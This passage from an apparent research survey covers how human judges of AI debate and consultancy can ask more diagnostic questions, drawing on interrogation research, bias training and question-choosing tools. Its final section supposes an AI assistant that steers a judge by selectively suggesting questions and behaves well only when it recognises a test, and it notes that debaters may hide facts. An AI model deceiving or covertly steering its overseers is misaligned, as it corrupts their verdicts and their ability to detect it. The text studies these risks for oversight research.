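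Witnesses also swear to tell the truth and can be prosecuted for lying, and some have no stake in who wins. A debater has no comparable reason to be honest. In the story experiments, the closest equivalent to a disinterested witness is the story's text, which the judge can see through verified quotations. Without such a text, a judge who tries to cross-check claims, as jurors usefully do, may have nothing to check them against.

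Jurors must not draw any conclusion from an unanswered question, because the rules of evidence may have prevented an answer. When a debater in an AI debate avoids a fair question, the judge should usually count it against the debater, who may have no good answer.

Finally, courts are slow to answer jurors' questions. In one Arizona trial where the defendant had admitted negligence, a juror asked how someone could be negligent and not at fault. The question was sensible, because the plaintiff still had to prove that the negligence had caused an injury. The judge replied that there might be more information later if the juror still had a question. No juror asked again. An AI debater could have explained the distinction in seconds, and the juror could have followed up immediately.

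## Training people to ask better questions

Jurors allowed to question witnesses often asked nothing, and players who could ask anything about a Battleship board usually asked mediocre questions. Training might help with both. Researchers have tried changing what people keep in mind when they choose a question, what they know about the likely answers, which kinds of question they can think of, and how they deal with someone who may be lying. Practice with feedback produced some of the largest improvements, but it requires cases where someone already knows the right answer.

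### Looking for two rules at once

The easiest intervention is to change the instructions. In the usual version of Wason's 2-4-6 task, about 20% of people get the rule right the first time they announce it. In 1980, Tweney and others instead asked people to find two rules, one for sets of numbers called DAX and one for sets called MED. DAX sets were in ascending order and MED sets were all the others. With these instructions, 60% were right on their first announcement.

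The labels add no information, since "DAX" means "fits the rule" and "MED" means "doesn't fit". But someone who thinks that DAX sets go up by two now also needs a theory of MED sets, perhaps that they go up by other amounts. They might test that theory with 2-4-7, expecting "MED", and hear "DAX" instead. This is a positive test of their theory about MED and a negative test of their theory about DAX, so people can keep their habit of positive testing and still find out that they are wrong.

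Another explanation is that people make poor use of negative information, and "Med" sounds more like a discovery than "doesn't fit" does. Ball and Gale (2006), in *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 task*, tested this by giving two groups the two-rule instructions, one with the labels "Dax" and "Med" and the other with "fits" and "does not fit". Both groups did better than people usually do, so the wording can't be the main reason. The first explanation is incomplete too, because people can also succeed when the two rules are not exact opposites. They tend to succeed when they try more varied sets, and having a second rule to find may encourage that.

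All these experiments compare people following different instructions. They don't show whether someone who has looked for two rules once will do so again without a reminder, so it would be safer to repeat the instruction in every session than to teach it once.

A debate judge already has two answers to compare, but may still ask only about the one they favour. The equivalent instruction would be to find out what in the story supports each answer. That instruction might help less in a consultancy, where the judge has to get this evidence from the consultant.

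### Learning the probabilities by experience

Students in the plankton experiment by Nelson and colleagues chose features differently when they had learned the probabilities by trial and error. The 129 students practised with immediate feedback until they made the best available guess almost every time. The median student needed between 690 and 1,082 specimens to reach that level, depending on the version of the task, and 16 students did not reach it in the two hours available.

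In one version of the test that followed, 70% of specimens belonged to the common species, and students could look at one of two features, here called the claw and the eye. The claw proved that a specimen belonged to the common species 40% of the time, and otherwise left the two species about equally likely. It never gave students a reason to guess the rare species, so those who looked at it would be right 70% of the time, the same as if they always guessed the common species. The eye identified a specimen as the rare species only 7% of the time, but students who looked at it would be right 77% of the time.

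After learning from experience, 82% of students preferred the eye, compared with 27% who preferred the equivalent feature after reading the same probabilities in a written summary. Across the four versions, 82% to 97% of experienced students preferred the feature that most improved their guesses, compared with 27% to 65% of students who worked from the written numbers.

This skill did not transfer even to a very similar problem. Immediately after the plankton task, the same students answered written questions about imaginary aliens that used exactly the same probabilities. Nelson and colleagues found no relationship between a student's choices in the two tasks.

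Training a judge this way would also take a long time. If a practice debate takes ten minutes, 690 of them would take 115 hours. A debate also allows far more kinds of question and reply than a task involving two features of a plankton specimen.

In a follow-up experiment, students chose between two features that improved their guesses equally, but one gave more information and sometimes certainty. Only 12 of 22 students preferred it. Practice in which judges give a verdict after a single question may also teach them to ignore questions that help only when others follow.

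### Teaching kinds of question

A more direct approach is to show pupils what good questions look like. *Teaching Students to Generate Questions* (Rosenshine, Meister and Chapman, 1996) reviewed 26 studies in which pupils learned to ask questions about what they were reading, using prompts such as a list of question words or half-finished questions like "How are … and … alike?". The median effect was 0.86 standard deviations on comprehension tests that the experimenters had written, enough to move an average pupil to about the 81st percentile, and 0.36 on standardised tests, enough to move one to about the 64th. The difference suggests that some of the benefit was specific to tests that resembled the lessons.

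These pupils could read the text and were trying to understand it, not to decide which of two people was lying about it. The studies measured their comprehension, not how informative their questions were. Even so, a judge could use half-finished questions such as "Can you quote a passage in which …?" or "What comes immediately before …?". Seeing examples did not make Battleship players' questions more informative overall, so judges would need to practise choosing which half-finished question to use as well as completing it.

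Young children tend to play Twenty Questions inefficiently, checking one possibility at a time ("Is it the dog?"), while older children and adults more often rule out several at once ("Does it have a tail?"). In an experiment reported by Ruggeri, Lombrozo and colleagues (2016) in *Sources of Developmental Change in the Efficiency of Information Search*, children and adults saw 20 cards with words on them. They asked more questions that covered several possibilities when the cards had general words such as "dog" than when they had specific ones such as "Dalmatian". Describing the problem differently improved their questions without any teaching.

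Ruggeri and colleagues found that 7- and 10-year-olds were much more likely than adults to keep asking questions after only one possibility remained. Learning when to stop might have been as useful to the children as learning what to ask. Judges in the debates run by Michael and colleagues, by contrast, often stopped too soon.

### Holding evidence back

Long experience of questioning suspects doesn't seem to make people good at it. In *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (Hartwig, 2005), 30 police investigators questioned students who might have taken part in a staged drug deal. The investigators averaged nearly 22 years in the police and could ask whatever they liked. They judged 56.7% of the students correctly, which was not reliably better than guessing, and did exactly as well when they watched a colleague's interview on video.

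Lack of feedback may be one reason. Hartwig gives the example of customs officers, who never learn what was in the bags they chose not to search. An officer who catches a smuggler by luck may become more confident in a useless theory about how smugglers behave. A supervisor who accepts an AI's answer without checking it is in the same position.

Hartwig and colleagues developed a technique called the strategic use of evidence. Suppose that a witness saw a suspect's car near the scene of a crime. If the interviewer mentions this at the start, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for being there. The technique delays that moment:

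1. Before the interview, the interviewer reads the case file and picks out facts that a guilty person would probably want to hide, such as the position of the car.
2. The interviewer asks for a free account of the day without mentioning any of these facts.
3. The interviewer asks specific questions around each fact, such as whether the suspect has a car, what it looks like, whether they used it that day and where they drove.
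4. Only then does the interviewer reveal the evidence and compare it with what the suspect has said.

Innocent suspects usually mention the incriminating facts because they expect that telling the truth will protect them, while guilty suspects tend to leave these facts out of their free account and deny them when asked directly. The technique makes a question diagnostic by controlling what the answerer knows.

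The same idea applies to a consultancy, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a judge has privately confirmed a fact in the story that seems to count against the consultant's answer. When the judge asks about that part of the story, a consultant whose answer is right mentions the fact 90% of the time. A consultant whose answer is wrong also mentions it 90% of the time if they know the judge has seen it, but only 40% of the time if they don't. If the judge starts out 50% confident that the answer is right, the question provides 0.21 bits of information on average when the judge has kept the fact private, and none when they have revealed it.

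Hartwig first tested when interviewers should reveal their evidence. Students either stole money from a briefcase in a shop or touched the briefcase for an innocent reason, so the same fingerprint evidence applied to both groups. Other students then watched videos of their interviews. Those who saw the interviewer reveal the evidence late judged just over 60% of suspects correctly, compared with just over 40% for those who saw it revealed early.

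The main trial, published in 2006, tested whether people could learn the technique. Half of 82 police trainees took a session of about three hours in which they studied videotaped examples, learned to plan questions from a case file and practised on each other. The session did not cover how liars look or sound. Each of the 82 trainees then interviewed one suspect in a similar mock theft.

| Interviewers | Liars judged correctly | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Overall |
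|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 85.7% | 85.0% | 85.4% |
| Untrained | 55.0% | 57.1% | 56.1% |

Someone who had no idea whether a suspect was lying would gain about 0.40 bits of information from a trained interviewer's verdict and about 0.01 from an untrained one's. Lying suspects contradicted the evidence more when the interviewer was trained, and trained interviewers used those contradictions to judge who was lying. With only 41 interviews in each group, the improvement in accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 48 percentage points.

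Later results are less impressive. In a similar trial of 59 American law enforcement officers, trained officers were right 65% of the time and untrained officers 43%. In another study, five police officers each interviewed 30 mock suspects, using three techniques they had learned. Their accuracy was about 48% when they held the evidence back, 50% when they revealed it early, and 70% with a new "tactical" technique. *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) supports the basic mechanism, since guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually rather than early. But it also found signs that small studies had exaggerated some of the effects.

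### Practice against simulated liars

AI models can now provide practice in questioning. Li, Granhag and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language model based AI suspects to train strategic use of evidence*, divided 78 interviewers with no special background into three groups. One group received no training, another received about 20 minutes of written and video instruction, and the third received the same instruction and then questioned two AI suspects for about half an hour. After each practice interview, the experimenter told the interviewers whether they had revealed the evidence too early and whether the suspect had been lying.

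The instruction included a way to reveal each piece of evidence in stages. An interviewer might first say they have information placing the suspect in a certain part of the city, and only later mention camera footage of an exact address. At each stage, a liar has another chance to deny something the interviewer can prove.

Every interviewer then spent up to ten minutes questioning a person who was playing a suspect in a bomb plot.

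| Training | Average times a liar contradicted the evidence | Liars judged correctly | Truth-tellers judged correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 69% | 23% | 46% |
| Instruction | 4.5 | 77% | 46% | 62% |
| Instruction and practice | 4.5 | 77% | 100% | 88% |

Instruction alone tripled the number of contradictions, and adding practice did not increase it further. Practice also made interviewers no more likely to reveal evidence in stages. It seems to have improved how they interpreted replies rather than how they asked questions. Interviewers who had not practised accused most of the truthful people, while those who had practised accused none.

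This is surprising because both AI suspects played liars, so nobody had practised with an honest one. Perhaps a person who volunteered the facts seemed obviously different after two evasive suspects. Each group had only 13 truth-tellers, and the overall difference between instruction with and without practice fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). The interviewers were also tested on the day of their training, so the result might not last.

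### How long interviewing skills last

Much of the evidence on whether interviewers keep their skills comes from people who interview children about suspected abuse. They learn to ask open questions that don't suggest an answer. This is a different skill from asking diagnostic questions, but maintaining it is similar. Akca, Dion-Larivière and Eastwood (2021), in *Assessing the efficacy of investigative interviewing training courses*, describe the results of such courses as notably mixed.

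Continuing feedback seems to matter a great deal. *The effects of intensive training and ongoing supervision* (2002) reports that interviewers improved dramatically when they received detailed individual comments on their recent interviews after intensive training. Lamb, Sternberg and colleagues (2002), in *Is Ongoing Feedback Necessary to Maintain the Quality of Investigative Interviews*, compared 37 interviews that eight experienced investigators conducted under regular supervision with 37 matched interviews that the same people conducted immediately after the supervision ended, and found that quality declined. Farrugia, Oxburgh and Gabbert (2024), in *Evaluation of Forensic Interviews and Interrogations*, write that interviewers' skills drop significantly after six months and that officers have few opportunities for refresher training.

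The benefits of simulated practice may last longer. In *Experience and Long‐Term Training Effects in Simulated Child Sexual Abuse Interviews*, 31 child protection workers and 35 students each interviewed four computer-generated children, and half of them received feedback after each interview. The feedback improved their interviews, and their performance had not declined substantially four months later. The professionals did no better than the students and gained no more from the training. In a separate trial with 22 police investigators, feedback on simulated interviews also improved their later interviews with real children. A judge would likewise need skills learned on practice cases to carry over to real ones.

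### Games against bias

Training can also target biases in general rather than questioning. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had people spend one session playing a computer game or watching a video about several common biases, including confirmation bias. The games, which included practice and personal feedback, reduced scores on tests of bias by at least 32% immediately and at least 24% two months later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% at both times. People also improved on types of problem that the training had not covered, although these were still test problems.

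In 2019, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge looked for effects of the training outside the laboratory. They studied 290 graduate students who worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The students did not know that the case was connected to the training. Those who had already been trained were less likely to choose the inferior option, the one that confirmed the hypothesis they had been given. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet were more sceptical in a 2021 review. They found only about a dozen adequate studies of whether the effects of such training last or transfer, and too little evidence that it improves real decisions.

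The business case is encouraging because people examined evidence less one-sidedly without a reminder. But the students already had the relevant information in front of them. A judge has to get it from an expert, and a less biased judge may still not know what to ask for.

### What a judge of AI debates could practise

None of the debate and consultancy experiments described above taught judges how to question experts and then measured the effect. Khan and colleagues came closest by showing judges the right answer after each practice question. Judges could then see whether their verdict was right, but not whether their questions had helped.

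People learn about questions slowly from that kind of feedback. In the asteroid example, a judge will be right 80% of the time after asking for a specific quotation and 55% of the time after asking "Can you support your answer?" A judge who knew only which verdicts were right would need to try each question in about 54 consultancies to have a good chance of noticing this difference. In a debate, where a good question might raise accuracy by only two percentage points, nobody could learn this way.

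A trainer could give much better feedback by using stories whose answers are known. After each practice session, the trainer could show the judge the passage that settles the answer and ask what question would have brought it up. The trainer could also rerun the judge's question with many AI experts on each side and show how often each side gave a convincing reply. This would give the judge something like Nelson and colleagues' hundreds of specimens without hundreds of full sessions. It could also teach the judge to interpret replies, the skill that practice improved most in Li and colleagues' experiment.

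The strategic use of evidence is harder to transfer. A judge in the story experiments usually has no evidence to hold back, and in a debate both experts see everything the judge says. A supervisor could get around this by privately reading one random page of the source, or by checking one step of an AI's work, before asking about that part.

The technique also requires honest people to be forthcoming. Debaters told to support their own argument, as Khan and colleagues' were, might hide an awkward fact even when they have the right answer. If experts with right answers mentioned the fact 60% of the time instead of 90%, the question in the earlier example would be worth 0.03 bits instead of 0.21.

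Of the liars in Hartwig's trial who faced trained interviewers, 42% expected to be believed, but only 14% were. An AI model in training, by contrast, would receive a lower reward each time a judge caught it, and might learn to admit anything the judge could plausibly know. A judge's knowledge of how one model lies may therefore not apply to the next. Refresher sessions would need to use the latest model, on new problems with known answers.

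## Tools that help a judge choose questions

Training takes hours and its effects can fade, but a tool can help in every session. People recognise good questions better than they invent them, so the obvious tool would suggest several questions and let the judge pick. Any language model can write the suggestions. Ranking them is harder, because it requires estimating how the expert would reply if the answer were right and if it were wrong.

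### Picking the best of ten

The program that Grand and colleagues used to pick questions for AI players in Battleship works as follows:

1. The program keeps a sample of boards that fit the shots fired so far. Each board has a weight that reflects how well it fits the answers so far.
2. A language model proposes up to ten questions.
3. The model translates each question into a few lines of code that work out the answer for any board.
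4. The program runs this code on every sampled board and adds up the weights of the boards where the answer is "yes". The total is the probability of a "yes".
5. It converts that probability into expected information gain, assuming that one answer in ten is wrong, and asks the question with the highest score.
6. When the answer arrives, it multiplies the weight of each board that agrees with it by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

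Suppose the sample has 1,000 boards with equal weights. A ship covers the bottom left corner on 50 of them, a ship is in the top row on 300, and the red ship is horizontal on 480. Asking about these three facts would gain 0.12, 0.46 and 0.53 bits, respectively, so the program asks whether the red ship is horizontal. If the answer is "yes", the 480 boards' share of the total weight rises from 48% to 89%. The other boards stay in the sample, so one mistaken answer can't eliminate the true board.

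This procedure raised the average gain by up to 0.227 bits per question, and the best average reached 94.2% of the maximum. The share of questions that yielded no gain fell from 18.5% to 0.2% for Llama-4-Scout and from 14.6% to 1.2% for GPT-4o.

However, better questions alone barely improved these two models' aim, apparently because the models made poor use of the answers. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's targeting score rose from 0.367 to 0.764, higher than GPT-5's unaided score of 0.716. A human judge with a list of excellent questions could also make poor use of the answers, since the list doesn't help the judge interpret them.

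### What could replace the boards

The program can sample boards because the rules of Battleship define every possible one. Grand and colleagues wrote their sampler by hand and say that in more general settings a system might have to learn one. The code in step 3 also assumes that the board determines the answer, but a consultant's reply depends on what the consultant wants the judge to believe.

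A tool for the asteroid consultancy would therefore need to sample both plots and replies. A language model could write ten plots in which the grandfather buys the asteroid and ten in which he doesn't. For each plot, another copy of the model could answer each candidate question while playing a consultant who has to argue that the grandfather bought the asteroid. If the simulated consultant produces a convincing passage for eight of the first ten plots and two of the second ten, the quotation question scores 0.28 bits, as before.

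Twenty plots are too few for a reliable score. The same question would score 0.12 bits with counts of seven and three, and 0.53 bits with nine and one. More plots would reduce this random error, but they would not help if the model generates the wrong kinds of story or makes its consultants worse liars than the real consultant.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of this idea in *BED-LLM*, where language models played Twenty Questions without a list of possible targets. The model proposes possible targets and discards any that don't fit all the earlier answers. It then writes candidate questions, estimates how likely each reply would be for each remaining target, and uses those estimates to calculate expected information gain. Across six models and three types of target, this method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared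 with simply telling the model to ask good questions. GPT-4o identified 93 out of 100 animals instead of 45.

Checking possibilities against the earlier answers was essential. Without it, GPT-4o identified only 25 animals, fewer than with no method. Calculating how informative each question would be also helped. When GPT-4o instead picked the question that seemed most informative from the same kind of candidate list, it identified 70. People who choose from a list without the calculation may likewise miss some of the benefit.

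The method also avoids questions whose answers are unpredictable but irrelevant. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of a player trying to identify a famous person. It is hard to predict whether the person is European, and almost as hard to predict whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal. But the first question yields about 0.80 bits of information and the second about 0.01 (the figures are illustrative), because knowing who the person is would settle the first and tell you almost nothing about the second. A judge who asks a consultant to describe the story's setting has a similar problem, because the reply could be almost anything, whichever answer is right.

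Choudhury and colleagues' method predicts each reply from the hypothesis alone and ignores earlier replies. This works if the hypothesis is "the target is a zebra", because knowing that is nearly enough to predict the replies. It doesn't work if the hypothesis is only that some claim is true or false, which is the judge's situation in debate and consultancy. Suppose a consultant can't quote the passage in which the grandfather buys the asteroid, and the judge's credence falls from 50% to 20%. The judge then asks for the same passage in different words, and the consultant fails again. A program that treats the two failures as independent would lower the credence to 6%, but if the second failure was bound to follow the first, the credence should stay at 20%. Choudhury and colleagues advise including the earlier exchange when predicting replies in such cases.

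### Newer methods and a warning

More recent work has applied these methods to other problems. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that chooses its questions by information gain. This makes it more likely to find the product a customer wants, but it needs a complete list of products to start with. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), models chose which biology experiment to run next. Choosing experiments by calculating information gain from a model's own predictions yielded about 2.5 times as much information as letting the best model pick them directly, although the two approaches tied on one dataset. Strong models may therefore benefit from an explicit calculation, even though GPT-5 did not gain significantly from it in Battleship.

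Calculating information gain at every turn is slow and takes a lot of computation. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) tries to avoid this by training a language model to imitate a program that does the calculation. The skill did not carry over to tasks left out of training, so a model trained this way on games might not help a judge.

The test most like oversight used murder mysteries. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI detective 100 cases, each with five AI-played suspects it could question. The detective program used a language model to estimate how likely each reply would be if each suspect were guilty, looked two questions ahead, and stopped when one suspect's probability of guilt reached 80%. It named the murderer in 46.0% of cases, compared with 27.6% for a model that chose its own questions.

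But the result reversed when a separate reasoning model read the transcripts and named a suspect. This reader was right 94.9% of the time with transcripts from the model that chose its own questions, and only 43.0% with transcripts from the program. Arnould and colleagues suggest that the unaided model often asked outright whether a guess was correct, and that a confirmation made the reader's job easy. If so, the 94.9% may be a poor measure of the quality of its other questions. Still, a tool can choose questions that suit its own calculations but give a reader little useful evidence. Researchers should therefore judge a question-choosing tool by whether the people who use it reach correct verdicts, not by its own estimate of what they learned.

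Replies are also hard to sort into categories. When Arnould and colleagues replaced yes/no questions with multiple-choice ones, the success rate in the murder cases fell to 38.0% because the model wrote options that overlapped. A consultant's free-form replies would be even harder to sort.

### How people use an AI assistant

None of these methods used human judges. A related question, which UK AISI lists as open, is whether people who rate AI outputs with help from weaker AI systems tend to ignore the help or follow it uncritically. The best evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study that varied what an assistant showed to people checking facts.

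Participants researched sentences online if they wished and rated their accuracy. The sentences were written by Google's Gemini models. The assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. One group worked without the assistant, and nine others saw different parts of its output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. Its verdicts on these were right 60.5% of the time, so participants could not do well just by agreeing with it.

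Only the display that showed the search results and quotations but hid the assistant's reasoning and verdict reliably improved accuracy. It raised participants' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right. It did no detectable harm when the verdict was wrong, with accuracy at 64.0%, compared with 61.5% for people working alone.

Participants who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better, at about 85%, when the assistant was right. But they did significantly worse than people working alone when it was wrong, which cancelled out the benefit. Jain and colleagues had warned them in several places that the assistant could be mistaken.

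Another group saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, much like a one-round debate. Their accuracy was about the same as with no help, whether the assistant's usual verdict was right or wrong. They may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as the next longest display. So people can over-rely on an assistant or ignore it, depending on what they see.

The best kind of help also changed as people gained experience. In a later round, people from the same pool had more practice, and their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and the display with reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. A tool that helps new judges may therefore need to be replaced as they improve.

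In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Those who saw only passages retrieved by a search tool did about as well as those with the full document, and worked faster. An AI explanation of whether the document supported the answer also made people faster, but they trusted it too much and became less accurate. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people tended to adopt an AI's credibility ratings even when their own judgment had been right and the AI's was wrong.

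The tools that help judges most may also be the ones they rely on too much. In Battleship, the largest improvement came when the program worked out what the answers implied. For a judge, the equivalent would be a message such as "this reply should move you to 80%". That is close to a verdict, and people over-relied on verdicts. A list of questions is safer because it leaves the judgement to the judge, but it may help less. When Recchia and colleagues gave participants six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look into, the participants' accuracy did not improve. In the consultancies run by Khan and colleagues, judges did about as well with GPT-4-Turbo's questions as with their own.

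### Simpler aids

A tool could show the judge the probabilities behind a question without recommending a conclusion. Under the quotation question, the screen might display: "Of 100 consultants with the right answer, about 80 would find a convincing passage. Of 100 with the wrong answer, about 20 would." For "Can you support your answer?", the figures would be 95 and 85. Showing both figures side by side makes it obvious which question is better and reminds the judge of the rival hypothesis, which people often neglect. The figures would have to come from practice sessions with known answers or from a model's estimates, and the display would need to label any estimates clearly.

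A simpler aid is a prompt that tells the judge, before sending a question, to write down the reply they would expect if the answer is right and the reply they would expect if it is wrong. If both are "a plausible quotation", the judge should try another question. This requires no AI and would catch many requests for more evidence from the favoured side. The judge might still underestimate the expert by writing "the liar will have nothing to quote", which is the mistake the exercise should prevent. For the wrong-answer case, it would be better to ask for the best reply a skilled liar could give.

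Judges could also use a fixed list of checks on evidence:

- Has the software verified the quotation?
- Where in the source does it come, and what comes just before and after it?
- Could the other answer explain it equally well?
- Which claim has no evidence at all?

The second check would have exposed the misleading quotation in the debate about Teena's hike, where the conversation took place at dinner. Some indirect evidence supports focusing on this kind of detail. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, judges who cited physical evidence when explaining their verdicts were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for other judges. This is only a correlation. Careful judges may be more likely to mention physical evidence, and some debates may have contained more of it.

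An AI model could adapt such a list to the argument in front of the judge. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (2025) describes a system that won a contest for writing "critical questions", which expose the assumptions an argument depends on. The system gives a language model standard question templates for the type of argument, has it write several questions, then tells it to select the best three as a strict and sceptical judge. Such contests score the questions, not the decisions of people who use them, and *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (2025) reports that its scoring method leaves some questions without a score. Questions about an argument's assumptions are also unlikely to bring out evidence that nobody has mentioned.

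In a debate, each debater could propose a question for the other, and the judge could choose one. An honest debater who has read the story often knows what the opponent can't answer, and the judge only has to recognise a good question. A dishonest debater might propose something obscure that nobody could answer. To discourage this, the rules could require both debaters to answer the question the judge picks. The benefit over ordinary debate might be small, because debaters can already challenge each other in their speeches. It could be larger in consultancy, where a second copy of the model could write questions for the consultant without making any speeches.

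The table shows which of these aids the studies above tested with people who were judging AI output.

| Aid | Tested with people judging AI? | Result, or nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Program that picks the most informative question | No | Better results for AI players in most games |
| AI suggestions of what to look into | Yes | No improvement in accuracy |
| Search results and quotations without a verdict | Yes | More accurate at first, but not after practice |
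| Passages retrieved from the source | Yes | About as accurate as with the full document, and faster |
| AI verdict with reasoning | Yes | Over-reliance when the AI was wrong |
| Expected replies shown as numbers | No | People choose better questions when they see figures for both hypotheses |
| Writing down expected replies first | No | Imagining the opposite query made web searchers' beliefs less one-sided |
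| Fixed list of evidence checks | No | A correlation between citing physical evidence and being right |
| Questions proposed by the other debater | No | Cross-examination strengthens debate in theory |

### When the assistant is wrong or biased

An assistant may have the same blind spots as the experts, especially if it is a copy of the same model. Proposing ten questions is useful because only one of them has to be good. If each has a one in five chance of being good, and the chances are independent, the list has an 89% chance of containing at least one good question. But if all ten come from the same misunderstanding of the problem, the chance could be as low as 20%. Recchia and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4, whose suggestions were often unhelpful on the questions it had answered wrongly. Using models from different developers should help, though they will share some errors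 because they learn from much of the same text.

Ranking questions also introduces an error, because the question with the highest estimated score is often overrated. If ten questions are each worth 0.10 bits and the estimates are typically off by 0.05 bits in either direction, the highest estimate will be about 0.18 bits on average. When the expert may lie, the program will tend to overrate questions whose answers are harder to fake in its simulations than in reality. Estimating the top question's score again with new simulated replies would remove the part of the error that is due to chance, but it would not correct a wrong assumption about how well the expert can lie.

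A more serious worry is that the assistant could deliberately steer the judge without saying anything false. To get the judge to accept debater A's answer, it could suggest only questions that A can answer well. Each question would look reasonable, and the judge would have no way of noticing what had been left out.

The judge can limit an assistant's steering by writing a question before seeing its suggestions, which also keeps the judge in practice. Two assistants could work on opposite sides, one looking for questions that debater A would struggle to answer and the other doing the same for debater B. The people running the system could test for steering in sessions where they know the right answer, by giving some judges the assistant's list of questions and others a list from a different source. If the first group accepts one side's wrong answers more often than the second group does, the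 assistant is probably favouring that side. However, an assistant that can recognise a test could avoid steering during tests and still do it in real sessions.
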